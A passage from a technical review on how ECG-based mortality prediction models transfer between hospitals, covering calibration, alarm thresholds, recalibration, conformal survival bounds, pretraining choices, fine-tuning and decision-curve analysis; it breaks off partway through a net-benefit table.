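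In the intensive-care study, by contrast, the slope after rescaling was between 0.90 and 0.98 on Boston patients but 0.72 at the other hospitals. If the model gives one patient 20 times the odds of death of another, a slope of 0.72 means the true ratio is about 9. Some of the model's inputs were also recorded less often there. For example, 65% of patients had a score for level of consciousness, compared with 99% in Boston. Predictions tend to be too extreme when inputs carry less information than they did in training, but Uddin and colleagues did not test whether this explains the lower slope.

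One model can also have the better slope while another has the better average. Uddin and colleagues compared their network with gradient boosting, the method behind XGBoost. At the new hospitals, gradient boosting had the better slope (0.84) but a worse average, with calibration-in-the-large of −0.40, so its predicted odds were about 1.5 times too high overall. It ranked patients slightly better than a single version of the network did. The network's average was nearly correct, at −0.08, but that figure pools 205 hospitals, so the predictions could be too high at some and too low at others.

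### Few ECG mortality studies report calibration

Few published figures show how well ECG mortality models are calibrated at a new site. All 13 studies reviewed in *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for predicting mortality and major adverse cardiovascular events* report how well their models separate higher-risk from lower-risk patients, but some omit calibration. The review names three of the larger studies that report it (Sun et al., Ouyang et al. and Sau et al.) but doesn't give their calibration results.

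The review mentions one external failure, in which PreOpNet systematically overestimated the risk when a team in Basel tested it on high-risk surgical patients.

BenchECG judges its mortality models only by their ranking, so it has no calibration results for xECG or the other five networks.

### What happened to AIRE's threshold

Hospitals often use a model as an alarm that sounds when its output exceeds a fixed cut-off. Sensitivity is the share of patients who died that the alarm flags, and specificity is the share of survivors that it does not flag. Lin and colleagues list both measures for AIRE, the model of Sau, Pastika and colleagues (2024), and for the Taiwanese model of Tsai and colleagues. The last column of the table converts specificity into false alarms.

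| Model and test patients | Horizon | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms per 1,000 survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRE, Boston | 5 years | 75.3% | 75.8% | 242 |
| AIRE, CODE-15% | 5 years | 72.8% | 74.0% | 260 |
| AIRE, ELSA-Brasil | 5 years | 70.0% | 62.7% | 373 |
| AIRE, UK Biobank | 5 years | 82.0% | 32.8% | 672 |
| Tsai and colleagues, home hospital | 1 year | 37.0% | 97.4% | 26 |
| Tsai and colleagues, second Taiwanese hospital | 1 year | 39.4% | 95.7% | 43 |
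| Tsai and colleagues, SaMi-Trop | 2 years | 43.6% | 82.6% | 174 |
| Tsai and colleagues, CODE-15% | 5 years | 31.1% | 86.3% | 137 |

AIRE gives false alarms for 242 of every 1,000 survivors in Boston and 672 of every 1,000 in UK Biobank. The Taiwanese model gives fewer false alarms at every site, but in CODE-15% its false alarm rate is more than five times as high as at its home hospital, and it catches a smaller share of deaths.

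For AIRE's specificity to fall from 75.8% in Boston to 32.8% in UK Biobank, either the survivors' scores or the cut-off must have changed. UK Biobank's low death rate can't explain the fall by itself, because specificity is the proportion of survivors who score below the cut-off. If UK Biobank had fewer deaths but its survivors had the same ECGs as Boston's, the same proportion would score below the cut-off, and specificity would still be 75.8%.

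The positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who die, depends on the death rate. It was 62.5% in Boston and 5.2% in UK Biobank. The listed figures imply that about 35% of the Boston group and about 4.3% of the UK Biobank group died within five years. With Boston's sensitivity and specificity, the lower death rate alone would have reduced the predictive value to about 12%. The rest of the fall comes from the extra false alarms.

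These predictive values may also be higher than they would be in practice. By the same calculation, 14% of the CODE-15% patients in AIRE's test died within five years, about three times the Kaplan–Meier estimate of 4.7%. The test figure is probably higher because it left out survivors with less than five years of follow-up. At a mortality of 4.7%, AIRE's positive predictive value in CODE-15% would be about 12%, compared with the 31.2% that Lin and colleagues list.

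It is less clear why the survivors in UK Biobank set off so many alarms, since one would expect healthy volunteers to have lower scores than hospital patients. Lin and colleagues present the fall in specificity as an example of cut-offs that fail to carry over from the original site, but they don't explain how AIRE's cut-off was chosen. The UK Biobank scores also come from the version of AIRE fine-tuned on Brazilian primary care, whose outputs may be on a different scale from those of the Boston version. The fall may therefore reflect a change of model as well as a change of patients.

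Case mix can change specificity even if the model and the cut-off stay the same. Ozek and colleagues used one cut-off for all patients and found a specificity of 89.3% in people under 60, 72.3% in those over 75 and 70.2% in patients with atrial fibrillation. A hospital with older patients would therefore get more false alarms per 1,000 unaffected people. A change in equipment that raises every score would also increase false alarms.

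### Moving the threshold

A hospital can choose a new cut-off from its own patients, but this only trades false alarms against missed deaths. If the scores of survivors and of patients who die follow two bell curves of equal width, the AUROC determines which combinations of sensitivity and specificity are possible. Under this assumption, AIRE's AUROC of 0.831 in Boston and a specificity of 75.8% imply a sensitivity of about 74%, close to the actual 75.3%.

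In UK Biobank, where the AUROC was 0.654, a higher cut-off could bring specificity back to 75.8%, but the alarm would then catch only about 44% of deaths. A local threshold can't restore the performance AIRE had in Boston, because the model is worse at separating UK Biobank volunteers who died from those who survived.

Another option is to flag a fixed share of patients, such as the 10% with the highest scores. This controls the number of alarms even if the probabilities are wrong. The AIRE group did something similar when it divided patients into four risk groups. It used 5% of each dataset to set new boundaries and tested on the rest.

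Flagging the same share of patients at different hospitals can select groups with different risks. When Uddin and colleagues flagged the 10% of patients with the highest predicted risk in Boston, 62% to 67% of the flagged patients died, accounting for 44% to 50% of all deaths. At the other hospitals, 48% of flagged patients died, accounting for 40% of deaths. A doctor used to the Boston results would overestimate the risk to flagged patients elsewhere.

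### Recalibrating the baseline and the slope

Recalibration changes how a model converts scores into probabilities and leaves the network itself alone. The smallest correction is to the baseline. For a Cox model, the hospital computes scores for its own past patients and re-estimates the cumulative baseline hazard from their outcomes:

H₀(t) = Σ 1 / Σⱼ exp(φⱼ).

The outer sum runs over the deaths up to time t, and the inner sum runs over everyone still under observation at the time of each death. The new baseline survival is exp(−H₀(t)). In the four-patient example, A's death adds 1/12.99 and C's death adds 1/3.95, so H₀ at three years is 0.33 and baseline survival is 72%. Patient D's score of 0.9 gives a predicted three-year survival of 0.72^exp(0.9), or about 44%. Four patients are too few for a usable estimate.

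In the comparison between Brazil and Boston, this step would multiply the cumulative hazard by 9.3 and raise the predicted risk for the patient with twice the average hazard from 9% to 59%. Models that predict the risk in each interval separately have no such baseline hazard, so a hospital can instead add a constant to the log-odds of death in every interval, or apply Platt scaling to the risk at one horizon.

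If the slope is also wrong, the hospital can estimate the slope b on its own patients and multiply every score by it. With a slope of 0.72, the patient's hazard would be 1.65 times the average instead of twice the average, and the five-year risk in Boston would be about 52% instead of 59%. Multiplying by a positive b doesn't change the order of the patients.

### How many local deaths are enough?

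Uddin and colleagues conclude that their model would need local recalibration before any use in a new setting, but they don't say how many patients that would require. Standard errors give a rough estimate. With d deaths, the standard error of the logarithm of the observed-to-expected ratio is about 1/√d, and that of the slope of a Cox model is about 1/(σ√d), where σ is the standard deviation of the scores among the patients at risk. The table gives the deaths needed for a 95% confidence interval of the stated width.

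| What the hospital wants to know | Deaths needed |
|---|---|
| Overall risk to within about 20% | 115 |
| Overall risk to within about 10% | 425 |
| Slope to within 0.2, if σ is 1 | 95 |
| Slope to within 0.1, if σ is 1 | 385 |
| Slope to within 0.2, if σ is 0.5 | 385 |

The slope is harder to estimate where patients have similar risks, because their scores vary little. Ozek and colleagues fitted their correction on 287 patients with the condition, and Uddin and colleagues theirs on 399 deaths.

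The number of patients needed depends on the death rate. To observe 115 deaths, a clinic with a five-year mortality of 4.7% needs about 2,450 patients with complete follow-up, while a hospital with a five-year mortality of 36% needs about 320. The ECGs must be at least five years old, and treatment may have changed since they were recorded. Recalibrating a one-year risk requires only one year of follow-up, but fewer patients die in that time.

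### What recalibration can't repair

Neither correction improves the ranking of patients. If an imported network does not distinguish signs of acute illness from signs of ageing, its C-index will be as low after recalibration as before. Only new inputs or retraining on local data could raise it.

The corrected probabilities can also be right on average but wrong for particular groups. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are outpatients with a five-year mortality of 20%, and the other half are inpatients with 52%. If the network gives both groups similar scores, a new baseline corrects the average predicted risk to 36%, but the predictions are too high for the outpatients and too low for the inpatients. A separate baseline for each group would fix this example, but each group would need enough deaths to estimate its baseline.

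Recalibration also relies on the local death records. If a hospital's records miss one death in five, the corrected risks will be about a fifth too low. The true five-year mortality in the Boston data is similarly uncertain, probably between 24.5% and 36%. For the patient with twice the average hazard, that means a risk between 43% and 59%. More patients from the same records wouldn't narrow this range.

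### Survival bounds with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a way to put a guaranteed margin around a model's output without assuming that the model is right. For survival, the output can be a lower bound L(x), a time that the patient should outlive with a chosen probability such as 90%:

P(T ≥ L(X)) ≥ 0.9.

To build such a bound, researchers set aside calibration patients whose data were not used to train the model. For each patient, the model predicts the time by which the chance of having died reaches 10%. If everyone's time of death is known, the researchers compute how far each prediction overshot it. With 99 calibration patients, they take the 90th smallest overshoot and subtract it from the prediction for a new patient. If all 100 patients, including the new one, are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely, the new patient's overshoot is equally likely to have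 any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest calibration overshoot. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the bounds are then shorter and less useful.

Censoring complicates this because many times of death are unknown. A simple solution is to treat the end of follow-up as the time of death. The bounds remain valid because patients live at least that long, but they can be far too low. *A Multi-Cohort Validation of Censoring-Aware Conformal Lower Predictive Bounds* (Hong, 2026) tested an alternative on models that predict cancer survival from images of tumour tissue. This method chooses a cut-off time, uses only calibration patients whose follow-up could have lasted that long, and weights them to represent the others. If a patient died, so that the date their follow-up would otherwise have ended is unknown, the method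 fills in a plausible one.

In one group of kidney cancer patients, the median lower bound on survival time was 135 days with the simple method and 313 days with the weighted one. Estimated coverage, the share of patients who outlived their bound, was 95% and 91%, respectively. But the weighted method has a weaker guarantee, which holds only approximately, in large samples. It assumes that censoring is unrelated to survival among patients with the same inputs, and it requires a good estimate of either the censoring pattern or the survival times.

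The guarantee no longer holds when researchers calibrate the bounds at one site and use them at another. A new patient from a sicker population is more likely than the calibration patients to die before the bound, so the ranks are no longer equally likely. If a model gave everyone a bound of five years, about 95% of patients in CODE-15% would outlive it but only 64% in Boston, by the mortality figures used above. Researchers could not detect this difference from the Brazilian calibration data alone.

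Hong compared direct transfer with local calibration by applying models trained on one American tumour collection to three groups of patients from another.

| Patients | Local calibration: coverage and median bound | Direct transfer: coverage and median bound |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney cancer | 0.954, 322 days | 0.960, 330 days |
| Lung cancer | 1.012, 120 days | 1.002, 54 days |
| Womb cancer | 1.014, 275 days | 1.009, 226 days |

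Direct transfer did not visibly harm coverage, which stayed above the target of 0.90 in all three groups. The lung cancer bounds became less than half as long, so they were safe but less informative. This is weak evidence for transfer in general, because the groups had only 93 to 199 patients. Some coverage estimates exceeded 1, which true coverage cannot do, because the weighted estimate is unreliable in small samples with heavy censoring.

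Even with local calibration, the 90% coverage is an average over all patients. In a further experiment on two cancers, Hong adapted the bounds to groups of patients and used models that divided time more finely. Estimated overall coverage rose above 0.87, the minimum set in advance, but coverage in the worst-covered group stayed below it. For a hospital, this could mean that the bounds are too long for the patients most likely to die early.

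## What makes a model transfer better?

Recalibration can correct an imported network's probabilities but not how it ranks patients by risk. To improve the ranking, developers have to change how they pretrain the network, which patients they train it on, or how they adapt it to the new hospital. Much of the evidence for such changes comes from tests on the training hospital's own patients, and these tests can be misleading. In *PACE-ECG*, two versions of one network scored almost the same on patients from the training hospital (0.749 and 0.747) but differed much more on patients from another hospital database in the same city (0.719 and 0.650).

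### Matching ECGs from the same patient

The main experiment in *PACE-ECG* tests contrastive pretraining, which trains a network to give similar features to two matching inputs and different features to all others. Developers often create a matching pair by distorting one ECG in two ways, for example by adding noise or hiding part of the tracing. *PACE-ECG* instead pairs two ECGs taken from the same patient within 60 days.

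Each training batch contains 32 pairs, or 64 ECGs. For an ECG k with partner p, the loss is

Lₖ = −ln [exp(s(k, p)/0.3) / Σₗ exp(s(k, l)/0.3)],

where s is the similarity of two ECGs' features, from −1 to 1, and the sum runs over the other 63 ECGs. If all 63 are equally similar to k, the partner's share is 1/63 and the loss is 4.14. If the partner's similarity is 0.9 and everyone else's is 0, the share is 24% and the loss is 1.41.

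The network was also trained to estimate seven standard measurements, such as the width of the QRS complex, and to recognise two kinds of abnormality mentioned in the ECG reports. These extra tasks make it more likely to keep medically useful details that the matching task alone might discard.

The researchers pretrained the network on all 800,035 ECGs in MIMIC-IV-ECG and then froze it. They trained a small predictor on its features from the first ECG that MIMIC-IV patients had after a heart attack, then applied the predictor unchanged to heart attack patients in Boston and Atlanta from the Harvard-Emory database. They did the same with DeepECG-SSL, a published model that is 41 times larger (90.4 million parameters against 2.2 million) and was pretrained on more than 1.4 million ECGs. The table shows the AUROC for predicting death.

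| | MIMIC-IV | Harvard-Emory, Boston | Harvard-Emory, Atlanta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients (deaths) | 8,494 (3,074) | 10,222 (1,393) | 1,855 (329) |
| PACE-ECG | 0.788 | 0.769 | 0.732 |
| DeepECG-SSL | 0.773 | 0.728 | 0.685 |
| PACE-ECG's network, pairs made from a single ECG | 0.749 | 0.719 | 0.672 |
| PACE-ECG's network, no pretraining | 0.747 | 0.650 | 0.659 |

PACE-ECG's lead over DeepECG-SSL grew from 0.015 on MIMIC-IV patients to 0.041 in the other Boston cohort and 0.047 in Atlanta. The two models differ in architecture, data and pretraining method, so this comparison can't show which of these matters.

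The third row of scores is more informative because that version had the same architecture, pretraining data and extra tasks as PACE-ECG, and differed only in how the researchers formed the pairs. Using two recordings from the same patient raised the AUROC by 0.049 in the external Boston cohort (95% interval 0.037 to 0.053) and by 0.059 in Atlanta (0.039 to 0.070). On MIMIC-IV patients, the gain was 0.039, but the interval ran from −0.029 to 0.051, so this gain could be due to chance. For predicting heart failure, the gains were 0.049 on MIMIC-IV patients and 0.068 in both external cohorts.

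This is good evidence that a change in pretraining can improve the ranking at a hospital that contributed no training data. It also fits the result for xECG, which had the highest fine-tuned score in Boston among the BenchECG models and could learn from several recordings of one patient.

It is less clear why the pairing helps. The researchers did not compare 60 days with other intervals or with pairs from any two visits, so the time limit may be unnecessary. They acknowledge that the network may be keeping stable patient traits, including demographic ones, as well as signs of disease. Age is an obvious candidate, because it barely changes in 60 days. If part of the gain comes from better estimates of age, that part would be of little use to a hospital that has the patient's date of birth. The study has no age-and-sex baseline that could settle this.

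Every MIMIC-IV test patient was in the pretraining data, which may have raised PACE-ECG's score in the first column but not in the other two. The outcome was any death recorded during follow-up, which varied in length between patients and cohorts, so the AUROC has no fixed time horizon. The researchers did not test calibration. They tested only two outcomes, both after a heart attack, and only one outside model.

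Some smaller design choices may also have helped. The network uses group normalisation, which rescales its internal signals using only the current ECG. The more common batch normalisation reuses averages from the training hospital, which may not suit another hospital's recordings. During pretraining, the researchers varied the ECGs' amplitude by up to 10%, added slow drift and sometimes removed one to three leads, which imitates some of the differences between recordings. All versions of the model used group normalisation, and the researchers did not report results without the pretraining changes, so the effect of either on transfer is unknown.

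### Larger models and more ECGs

The success of a small network raises the question of how much size matters. *Benchmarking ECG FMs* (Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff, 2025) compared eight pretrained models on 26 tasks, including mortality in MIMIC-IV. It also included two networks trained from scratch: Net1D, the convolutional network on which ECGFounder is built, and S4, a state-space model that processes the tracing in order while updating a compact memory. The table gives the AUROC for death, averaged over several time horizons. The "frozen" column shows results when the researchers trained only a small output layer.

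| Model | Parameters | Pretraining ECGs | Fine-tuned | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG-FM | 94 million | 1.5 million | 0.811 | 0.731 |
| ECGFounder | 34 million | 10.7 million | 0.810 | 0.769 |
| ECG-CPC | 4 million | 10.7 million | 0.803 | 0.785 |
| MERL | 5 million | 800,000 | 0.800 | 0.761 |
| S4, trained from scratch | 2 million | None | 0.793 | – |
| ECG-JEPA | 87 million | 174,000 | 0.792 | 0.788 |
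| ST-MEM | 90 million | 174,000 | 0.784 | 0.754 |
| ECGFM-KED | 10 million | 800,000 | 0.768 | 0.720 |
| Net1D, trained from scratch | 34 million | None | 0.744 | – |
| HuBERT-ECG | 97 million | 9.1 million | 0.722 | 0.723 |

Neither model size nor the amount of pretraining data predicts these scores well. HuBERT-ECG is the largest model and had 9.1 million pretraining ECGs, but it came last. S4 is the smallest and had no pretraining, yet no model was significantly better than it on mortality. (The paper's text gives S4 a mortality score of 0.874, but its results table gives 0.793, and so does the group's later study.)

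The apparent benefit of pretraining depends on the baseline. ECGFounder scored 0.066 higher than Net1D, the same kind of network without pretraining. ECG-CPC, which is built from S4 layers, scored only 0.010 higher than S4. A better architecture alone would therefore have achieved most of ECGFounder's gain.

These tests can't show which model would transfer best, because the researchers trained and tested the mortality predictors on patients of the same Boston hospital. They list the lack of tests on other populations as a limitation. Pretraining could help more on those populations, as it did in *PACE-ECG*. Compared with training from scratch, it raised the AUROC there by 0.041 on MIMIC-IV patients but by 0.119 and 0.073 in the external cohorts.

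However, that network trained from scratch had only about 2,000 deaths to learn from. The ResNet that Lukyanenko and colleagues trained from scratch on CODE-15% had about 5,300, and it scored only 0.01 below xECG in Boston. Pretraining may help transfer most when few patients in the training data have died, which would fit both results.

The eight models differ in almost everything. *Pretraining Strategies and Scaling for ECG Foundation Models* (Al-Masud and Strodthoff, 2026) offers a more controlled comparison of five methods for pretraining the same small S4-based network, on up to 11 million ECGs. The best method overall was contrastive predictive coding (CPC), in which the network learns to distinguish the true continuation of a tracing from other moments in the same recording. On mortality in MIMIC-IV, the five fine-tuned versions scored between 0.794 and 0.808, and none differed significantly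 from ECGFounder, ECG-JEPA or S4 trained from scratch. With frozen features, the scores ranged more widely, from 0.740 to 0.785.

More pretraining data improved performance on the pretraining task itself. For CPC, the loss was proportional to N^(−0.189), where N is the number of ECGs, so ten times as much data lowered it by about 35%. Al-Masud and Strodthoff conclude that most methods keep improving meaningfully up to 11 million ECGs.

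For CPC, though, their tables show little further gain on medical tasks beyond 753,000 pretraining ECGs. Its fine-tuned AUROC, averaged over the 11 diagnostic and heart-structure datasets they tested at every size, rose from 0.918 with 106,000 ECGs to 0.932 with 753,000, and was still 0.932 with 11 million. They did not publish mortality scores for the smaller pretraining sets.

Architecture made a more consistent difference. With CPC pretraining on 753,000 ECGs, the S4-based network scored 0.832 at detecting structural heart disease, compared with 0.812 for a transformer and 0.816 for Net1D. This test again used only one dataset, but in BenchECG's comparison across countries, the recurrent xECG also ranked Boston patients slightly better than a transformer with the same pretraining.

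### Which patients and which labels?

Which patients a model is pretrained on could matter more than how many. A model pretrained only on hospital patients may not learn features that distinguish healthy people from one another. Khattak and colleagues compared contrastive models and found the highest scores in UK Biobank. They concluded that the distribution of the data affects how well such models generalise.

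Al-Masud and Strodthoff compared two pretraining sources of almost the same size, 753,000 ECGs from the Harvard-Emory database and 759,000 from MIMIC-IV-ECG. MIMIC-IV-ECG gave slightly better results on most datasets. With CPC, for example, the AUROC for reading children's ECGs was 0.892 after pretraining on MIMIC-IV-ECG and 0.876 after pretraining on Harvard-Emory data. Both sources are American hospital collections, so a comparison of primary-care and hospital ECGs would be more relevant to the gap between Brazil and Boston.

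Another option is to give the network more information about each patient during pretraining. In *MS-ECG-FM*, Lewis, Chiu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to match about 720,000 MIMIC-IV ECGs with the patients' ECG reports, heart ultrasound reports, chest X-ray reports and discharge summaries. The idea is that an ECG report covers only what doctors usually recognise in a tracing, while the other documents describe diseases that may affect the ECG in subtler ways.

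On 98 diagnostic labels in datasets from other hospital systems, the network's average AUROC was 0.936. ECGFounder averaged 0.915, despite being pretrained on more than ten times as many ECGs. Lewis and colleagues trained a new final layer on each dataset, so the result shows that the network's features transfer but doesn't test whether a finished predictor would. A hospital might therefore be able to reuse the network to predict mortality, but it would still need its own patients' outcomes to train the final layer. Discharge summaries could plausibly help to predict death because they contain information about severe illness outside the heart, but the comparison covers only diagnoses.

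### Training on several hospitals at once

A model trained on patients from both Brazil and Boston is less likely to rely on patterns peculiar to either. In the abstract of a September 2025 version of their study, Lukyanenko and colleagues report that multi-site models outperformed site-specific models by 5% to 22%. They don't specify in the abstract which scores they compared, and the meaning of the result depends heavily on that.

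The top of the range can't come from a comparison with local models at their own sites, because the local network in Brazil, with age and sex, had a C-index of 0.82, and a 22% increase would bring it to a perfect 1.00.

The single-site scores suggest another reading. Suppose a multi-site model does exactly as well as each local model at its own site. Its average C-index over the three sites would be

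(0.82 + 0.78 + 0.76)/3 ≈ 0.79.

The next table compares this with the average score of each single-site network that uses the ECG, age and sex.

| Training site | Average C-index over all three sites | Improvement from a multi-site model that only matches the local ones |
|---|---|---|
| CODE-15% | 0.753 | 4% |
| MIMIC-IV-ECG | 0.743 | 6% |
| Boston Children's | 0.650 | 21% |

The resulting range of 4% to 21% is close to the reported one, though Lukyanenko and colleagues may have calculated theirs differently. The calculation shows that a multi-site model could produce gains of about this size without ranking patients any better than a local model does. Such a model would still be useful, because it could replace three.

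If all three sites contributed training patients, testing the model at each of them would be an internal test and would not show that the model works at a fourth hospital. It would be better to train the model on two sites and test it on the third, then repeat this with each site left out in turn.

Combining sites can also create a shortcut. Because CODE-15% files contain more padding and Boston patients die more often, a network trained on both can lower its loss by recognising the file format and giving everyone from Boston a higher risk. This raises the C-index if researchers calculate it over all patients together, because many pairs contain one patient from each site, but it doesn't improve the ranking of patients within the same hospital.

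Developers can make a model rely less on recognising the hospital by calculating the Cox loss separately for each hospital. Each patient who dies is then compared only with others from the same hospital, so recognising the hospital no longer lowers the loss. Researchers should also report a separate C-index for each hospital.

Privacy rules often keep hospitals from pooling their records. Federated training lets them train a shared model without exchanging those records. Each hospital trains a copy on its own patients and sends the updated weights to a central server, which averages them and returns the result for another round. The shared weights can still reveal some information about the patients.

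In federated training, the server usually gives hospitals with more data more weight in the average. With the public datasets, MIMIC-IV-ECG would get 77% of the weight if the server counted recordings but only 41% if it counted patients. This choice could determine whether the shared model works better in Boston wards or Brazilian clinics. None of the mortality studies discussed here used federated training, so they don't directly show how well such a model transfers.

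### Adapting to a new hospital without outcomes

A hospital may have many ECGs but few records of later deaths. Domain adaptation uses the unlabelled ECGs to adjust an existing model to that hospital. In a simple version, developers continue pretraining the model on local ECGs before training the mortality predictor.

Al-Masud and Strodthoff tested this on 11 datasets for diagnosis and heart structure. The extra step improved the CPC network's AUROC on nine of them, with an average gain of 0.006. The average gain for HuBERT++, another of their methods, was 0.003. They recommend the step whenever local data are available, but the gains are small. They also used local labels to train the final predictor, so the experiment doesn't show how much unlabelled ECGs would help on their own.

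Unlabelled ECGs show how a hospital's recordings look, so they can help a network adapt to different filters, noise or a higher share of abnormal rhythms, but they don't show how often patients with a given tracing die. For example, age predicts death much less strongly in the Boston data than in the Brazilian data, and a developer with only the Boston tracings couldn't discover this.

Reweighting, another form of domain adaptation, has the same limit. Developers can give more weight to training patients who resemble those at the new hospital, for example by counting older Brazilian patients several times. This can correct for covariate shift but not for concept shift, because the network still learns the risks from Brazilian patients.

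### Fine-tuning on local deaths

A network needs data on deaths among a hospital's patients to learn how ECGs relate to mortality there. Lukyanenko and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on local data, but their evidence is indirect because their published cross-site table compares imported networks with networks trained locally from scratch, not with fine-tuned imported networks.

Comparing two benchmarks gives more direct evidence. Al-Masud and colleagues fine-tuned ECGFounder, ST-MEM and ECG-JEPA on Boston patients, which raised the AUROC for death by 0.041, 0.030 and 0.004 compared with frozen features. In BenchECG, fine-tuning the same three models on Brazilian patients changed their C-index in Boston by at most 0.005. The results are only roughly comparable because the measures and output layers differ, but they suggest that fine-tuning helps mainly at the hospital whose patients were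 used for it.

Fine-tuning can also fail for technical reasons. Al-Masud and colleagues trained one half of the pretrained network at one hundredth of the new output layer's learning rate and the other half at one tenth. Without such differences, HuBERT-ECG and ECG-FM did not train. A hospital that gets a poor result from fine-tuning should therefore check the training settings before concluding that the model transfers poorly.

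AIRE's developers used three quarters of the Brazilian CODE data to fine-tune the version that they tested in ELSA-Brasil and UK Biobank.

It is hard to tell how much the fine-tuning helped, because the published comparison doesn't include the original Boston network's scores on the same two groups. The fine-tuning used no patients from either group, so those scores would show whether adapting the network to one low-risk population helps in others.

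### How much local data does fine-tuning need?

A learning curve shows how performance improves with the number of labelled patients. Al-Masud and colleagues fitted such curves for detecting structural heart disease, using the formula

error = C · N^(−α) + L₀,

where the error is 1 minus the AUROC, N is the number of training ECGs, α sets how fast the error falls and L₀ is the level it can't fall below. They then calculated how many ECGs a pretrained model needs to match an S4 network trained from scratch on 250 to 1,000 ECGs.

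| Model | ECGs needed, as a share of what S4 needs |
|---|---|
| ECG-JEPA | 11% to 42% |
| ECG-CPC | 21% to 40% |
| ECGFounder | 30% to 62% |

ECG-JEPA was the best choice with fewer than about 1,000 training ECGs, but its performance levelled off sooner, and ECG-CPC did better with more data. Small and large hospitals may therefore do best with different pretrained models.

Lewis and colleagues' results also show that better pretraining can make up for having fewer labels. On a smaller version of the same heart-structure dataset, their network had an AUROC of 0.817 with 10% of the training labels, while ECGFounder reached 0.792 with all of them.

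These figures probably don't carry over directly to mortality. The number of deaths limits a mortality model, and 1,000 patients from a clinic with a five-year mortality of 4.7% include only about 47 deaths. Structural heart disease is also closer than death to what an ECG measures. A learning curve that starts from an imported network and plots performance against the number of deaths would be more useful to hospitals than another comparison at full data size.

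A hospital may need relatively few deaths in its own data to train a model that outperforms imported ones. At the children's hospital, Lukyanenko and colleagues trained an ECG-only network on 42% of the patients, including about 700 who died, and it had a C-index of 0.77. The imported networks were trained on far more deaths, about 5,300 in Brazil and 16,000 in Boston, but scored 0.74 and 0.71.

This is probably a favourable case for local training, because children with heart malformations differ so much from the adults in the other datasets. The hospital also had several ECGs for many of the patients who died. A general hospital with 700 deaths might gain less from training its own network instead of using one from a similar hospital.

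### One broad model or many local ones?

Computing costs are not a strong argument against local models. Lukyanenko and colleagues' networks took an average of 4.5 hours to train on CODE-15% and 7.2 hours on MIMIC-IV-ECG. Pretraining takes more computing, but Al-Masud and colleagues pretrained ECG-CPC in three weeks on a single graphics processor, and a hospital can reuse the published weights. Linking ECGs to reliable death records, checking the results and updating the model probably cost more, and every hospital with its own model would have to do all three.

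A shared model makes most sense for small hospitals, because fine-tuning millions of weights on 50 or 100 local deaths is likely to fit chance features of those few patients. Such a hospital could use a network trained at several similar hospitals and adjust only its predicted probabilities.

Hospitals with several hundred deaths in their data can freeze a shared network and train only a small predictor on its features. In *PACE-ECG*, this predictor has about 33,000 weights, and the frozen network has 2.2 million. On MIMIC-IV patients, with about 2,000 deaths for training, the combination scored 0.788, compared with 0.747 for a network trained from scratch. Some patients were in both the pretraining and test data, which may have widened this difference.

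A hospital with thousands of recorded deaths will probably get better predictions from a model trained or fine-tuned on its own data. In Lukyanenko and colleagues' tests in Brazil and at the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-IV, local networks beat every network trained elsewhere by at least 0.07 on the concordance index.

A less obvious drawback of local training is that the hospital loses an independent test of the model. Once it has trained someone else's model on some of its patients' data, its remaining patients can provide only an internal test, not an external one. This matters less if the hospital will use the model only on its own patients, but the result no longer shows whether the model would work elsewhere. Ten hospitals that fine-tune the same network also end up with ten different models to test.

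Splitting data between training and testing is particularly difficult for small hospitals, because they have few deaths to divide. If a hospital has 400 recorded deaths and keeps half for testing, an AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about ±0.04, as large as many of the gains from fine-tuning. It can reduce this problem by scoring the imported and fine-tuned models on the same test patients and calculating an interval for the difference, which is usually narrower than the interval for either model alone. If the interval for the difference includes zero, the hospital has no good evidence that fine-tuning improved the model.

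## What evidence does safe clinical use need?

A hospital must decide how to act on an ECG model's predictions before using them in care, although it can measure the model's C-index without making that decision. The evidence it needs depends on the action it chooses. A high predicted risk of death within 90 days might lead a doctor to move a patient to intensive care. A high five-year risk might lead to a heart scan, treatment for blood pressure or a conversation about what care the patient wants.

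A doctor can't tell from a mortality score what is wrong with the patient. Lin and colleagues note in their review that software can highlight the part of a tracing that influenced a prediction, such as the QRS complex, but doctors usually can't see why that part indicates a high risk of death. Lin and colleagues also find little evidence for any standard way to manage patients with a high predicted risk. But HospiMedica's *AI Detects Hidden ECG Marker of Sudden Cardiac Death* reports that the team behind the Swedish sudden-death model wants to notify flagged patients and offer them a wearable heart monitor.

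The harm from a wrong prediction also depends on what doctors do with it. If they order a heart scan, a false alarm costs money and causes worry. If they admit the patient to intensive care, a false alarm may take a bed from someone who needs it more. In a conversation about care, an exaggerated risk could persuade a patient to give up treatment that would have worked. False reassurance is most dangerous when a low score leads a doctor to send home someone they would otherwise have kept in hospital.

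### Testing on the hospital's own records

A hospital can most easily test a model on data from its own past patients. In the meta-analysis *Prognostic Value of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Electrocardiography for All-Cause Mortality*, Ahn, Jang and colleagues found a pooled AUROC of 0.843 for predicting death, but only 0.758 in external validation. They consider local validation necessary before any hospital uses such a model, because results varied so much between studies.

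The hospital should compare the model with predictions from age and sex alone, check that its predicted probabilities are accurate, and look at its results in different groups of patients. Lin and colleagues cite a heart failure model that performed significantly worse in young Black patients, especially women. Such differences are easy to miss when a group has few deaths. With 20 deaths, an AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about ±0.12, so similar scores across groups are weak evidence that the model works equally well for all of them.

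### Is acting on the model better than not using it?

Decision-curve analysis compares models by the decisions they lead to. It starts from a threshold probability p, the risk at which a doctor would consider it just worth acting. With a threshold of 10%, the doctor accepts nine false alarms for each correct one, so a false alarm counts one ninth as much as a correct alarm. In general, the weight is p/(1 − p), and

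net benefit = [correct alarms − false alarms × p/(1 − p)] / number of patients.

Take an invented hospital with 1,000 patients, of whom 50 will die within a year, and a threshold of 10%.

| Strategy | Deaths flagged | False alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flag everybody | 50 | 950 | −0.056 |
| Age and sex | 30 | 170 | 0.011 |
| Imported ECG model | 36 | 264 | 0.007 |
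| Same model, recalibrated | 33 | 147 | 0.017 |

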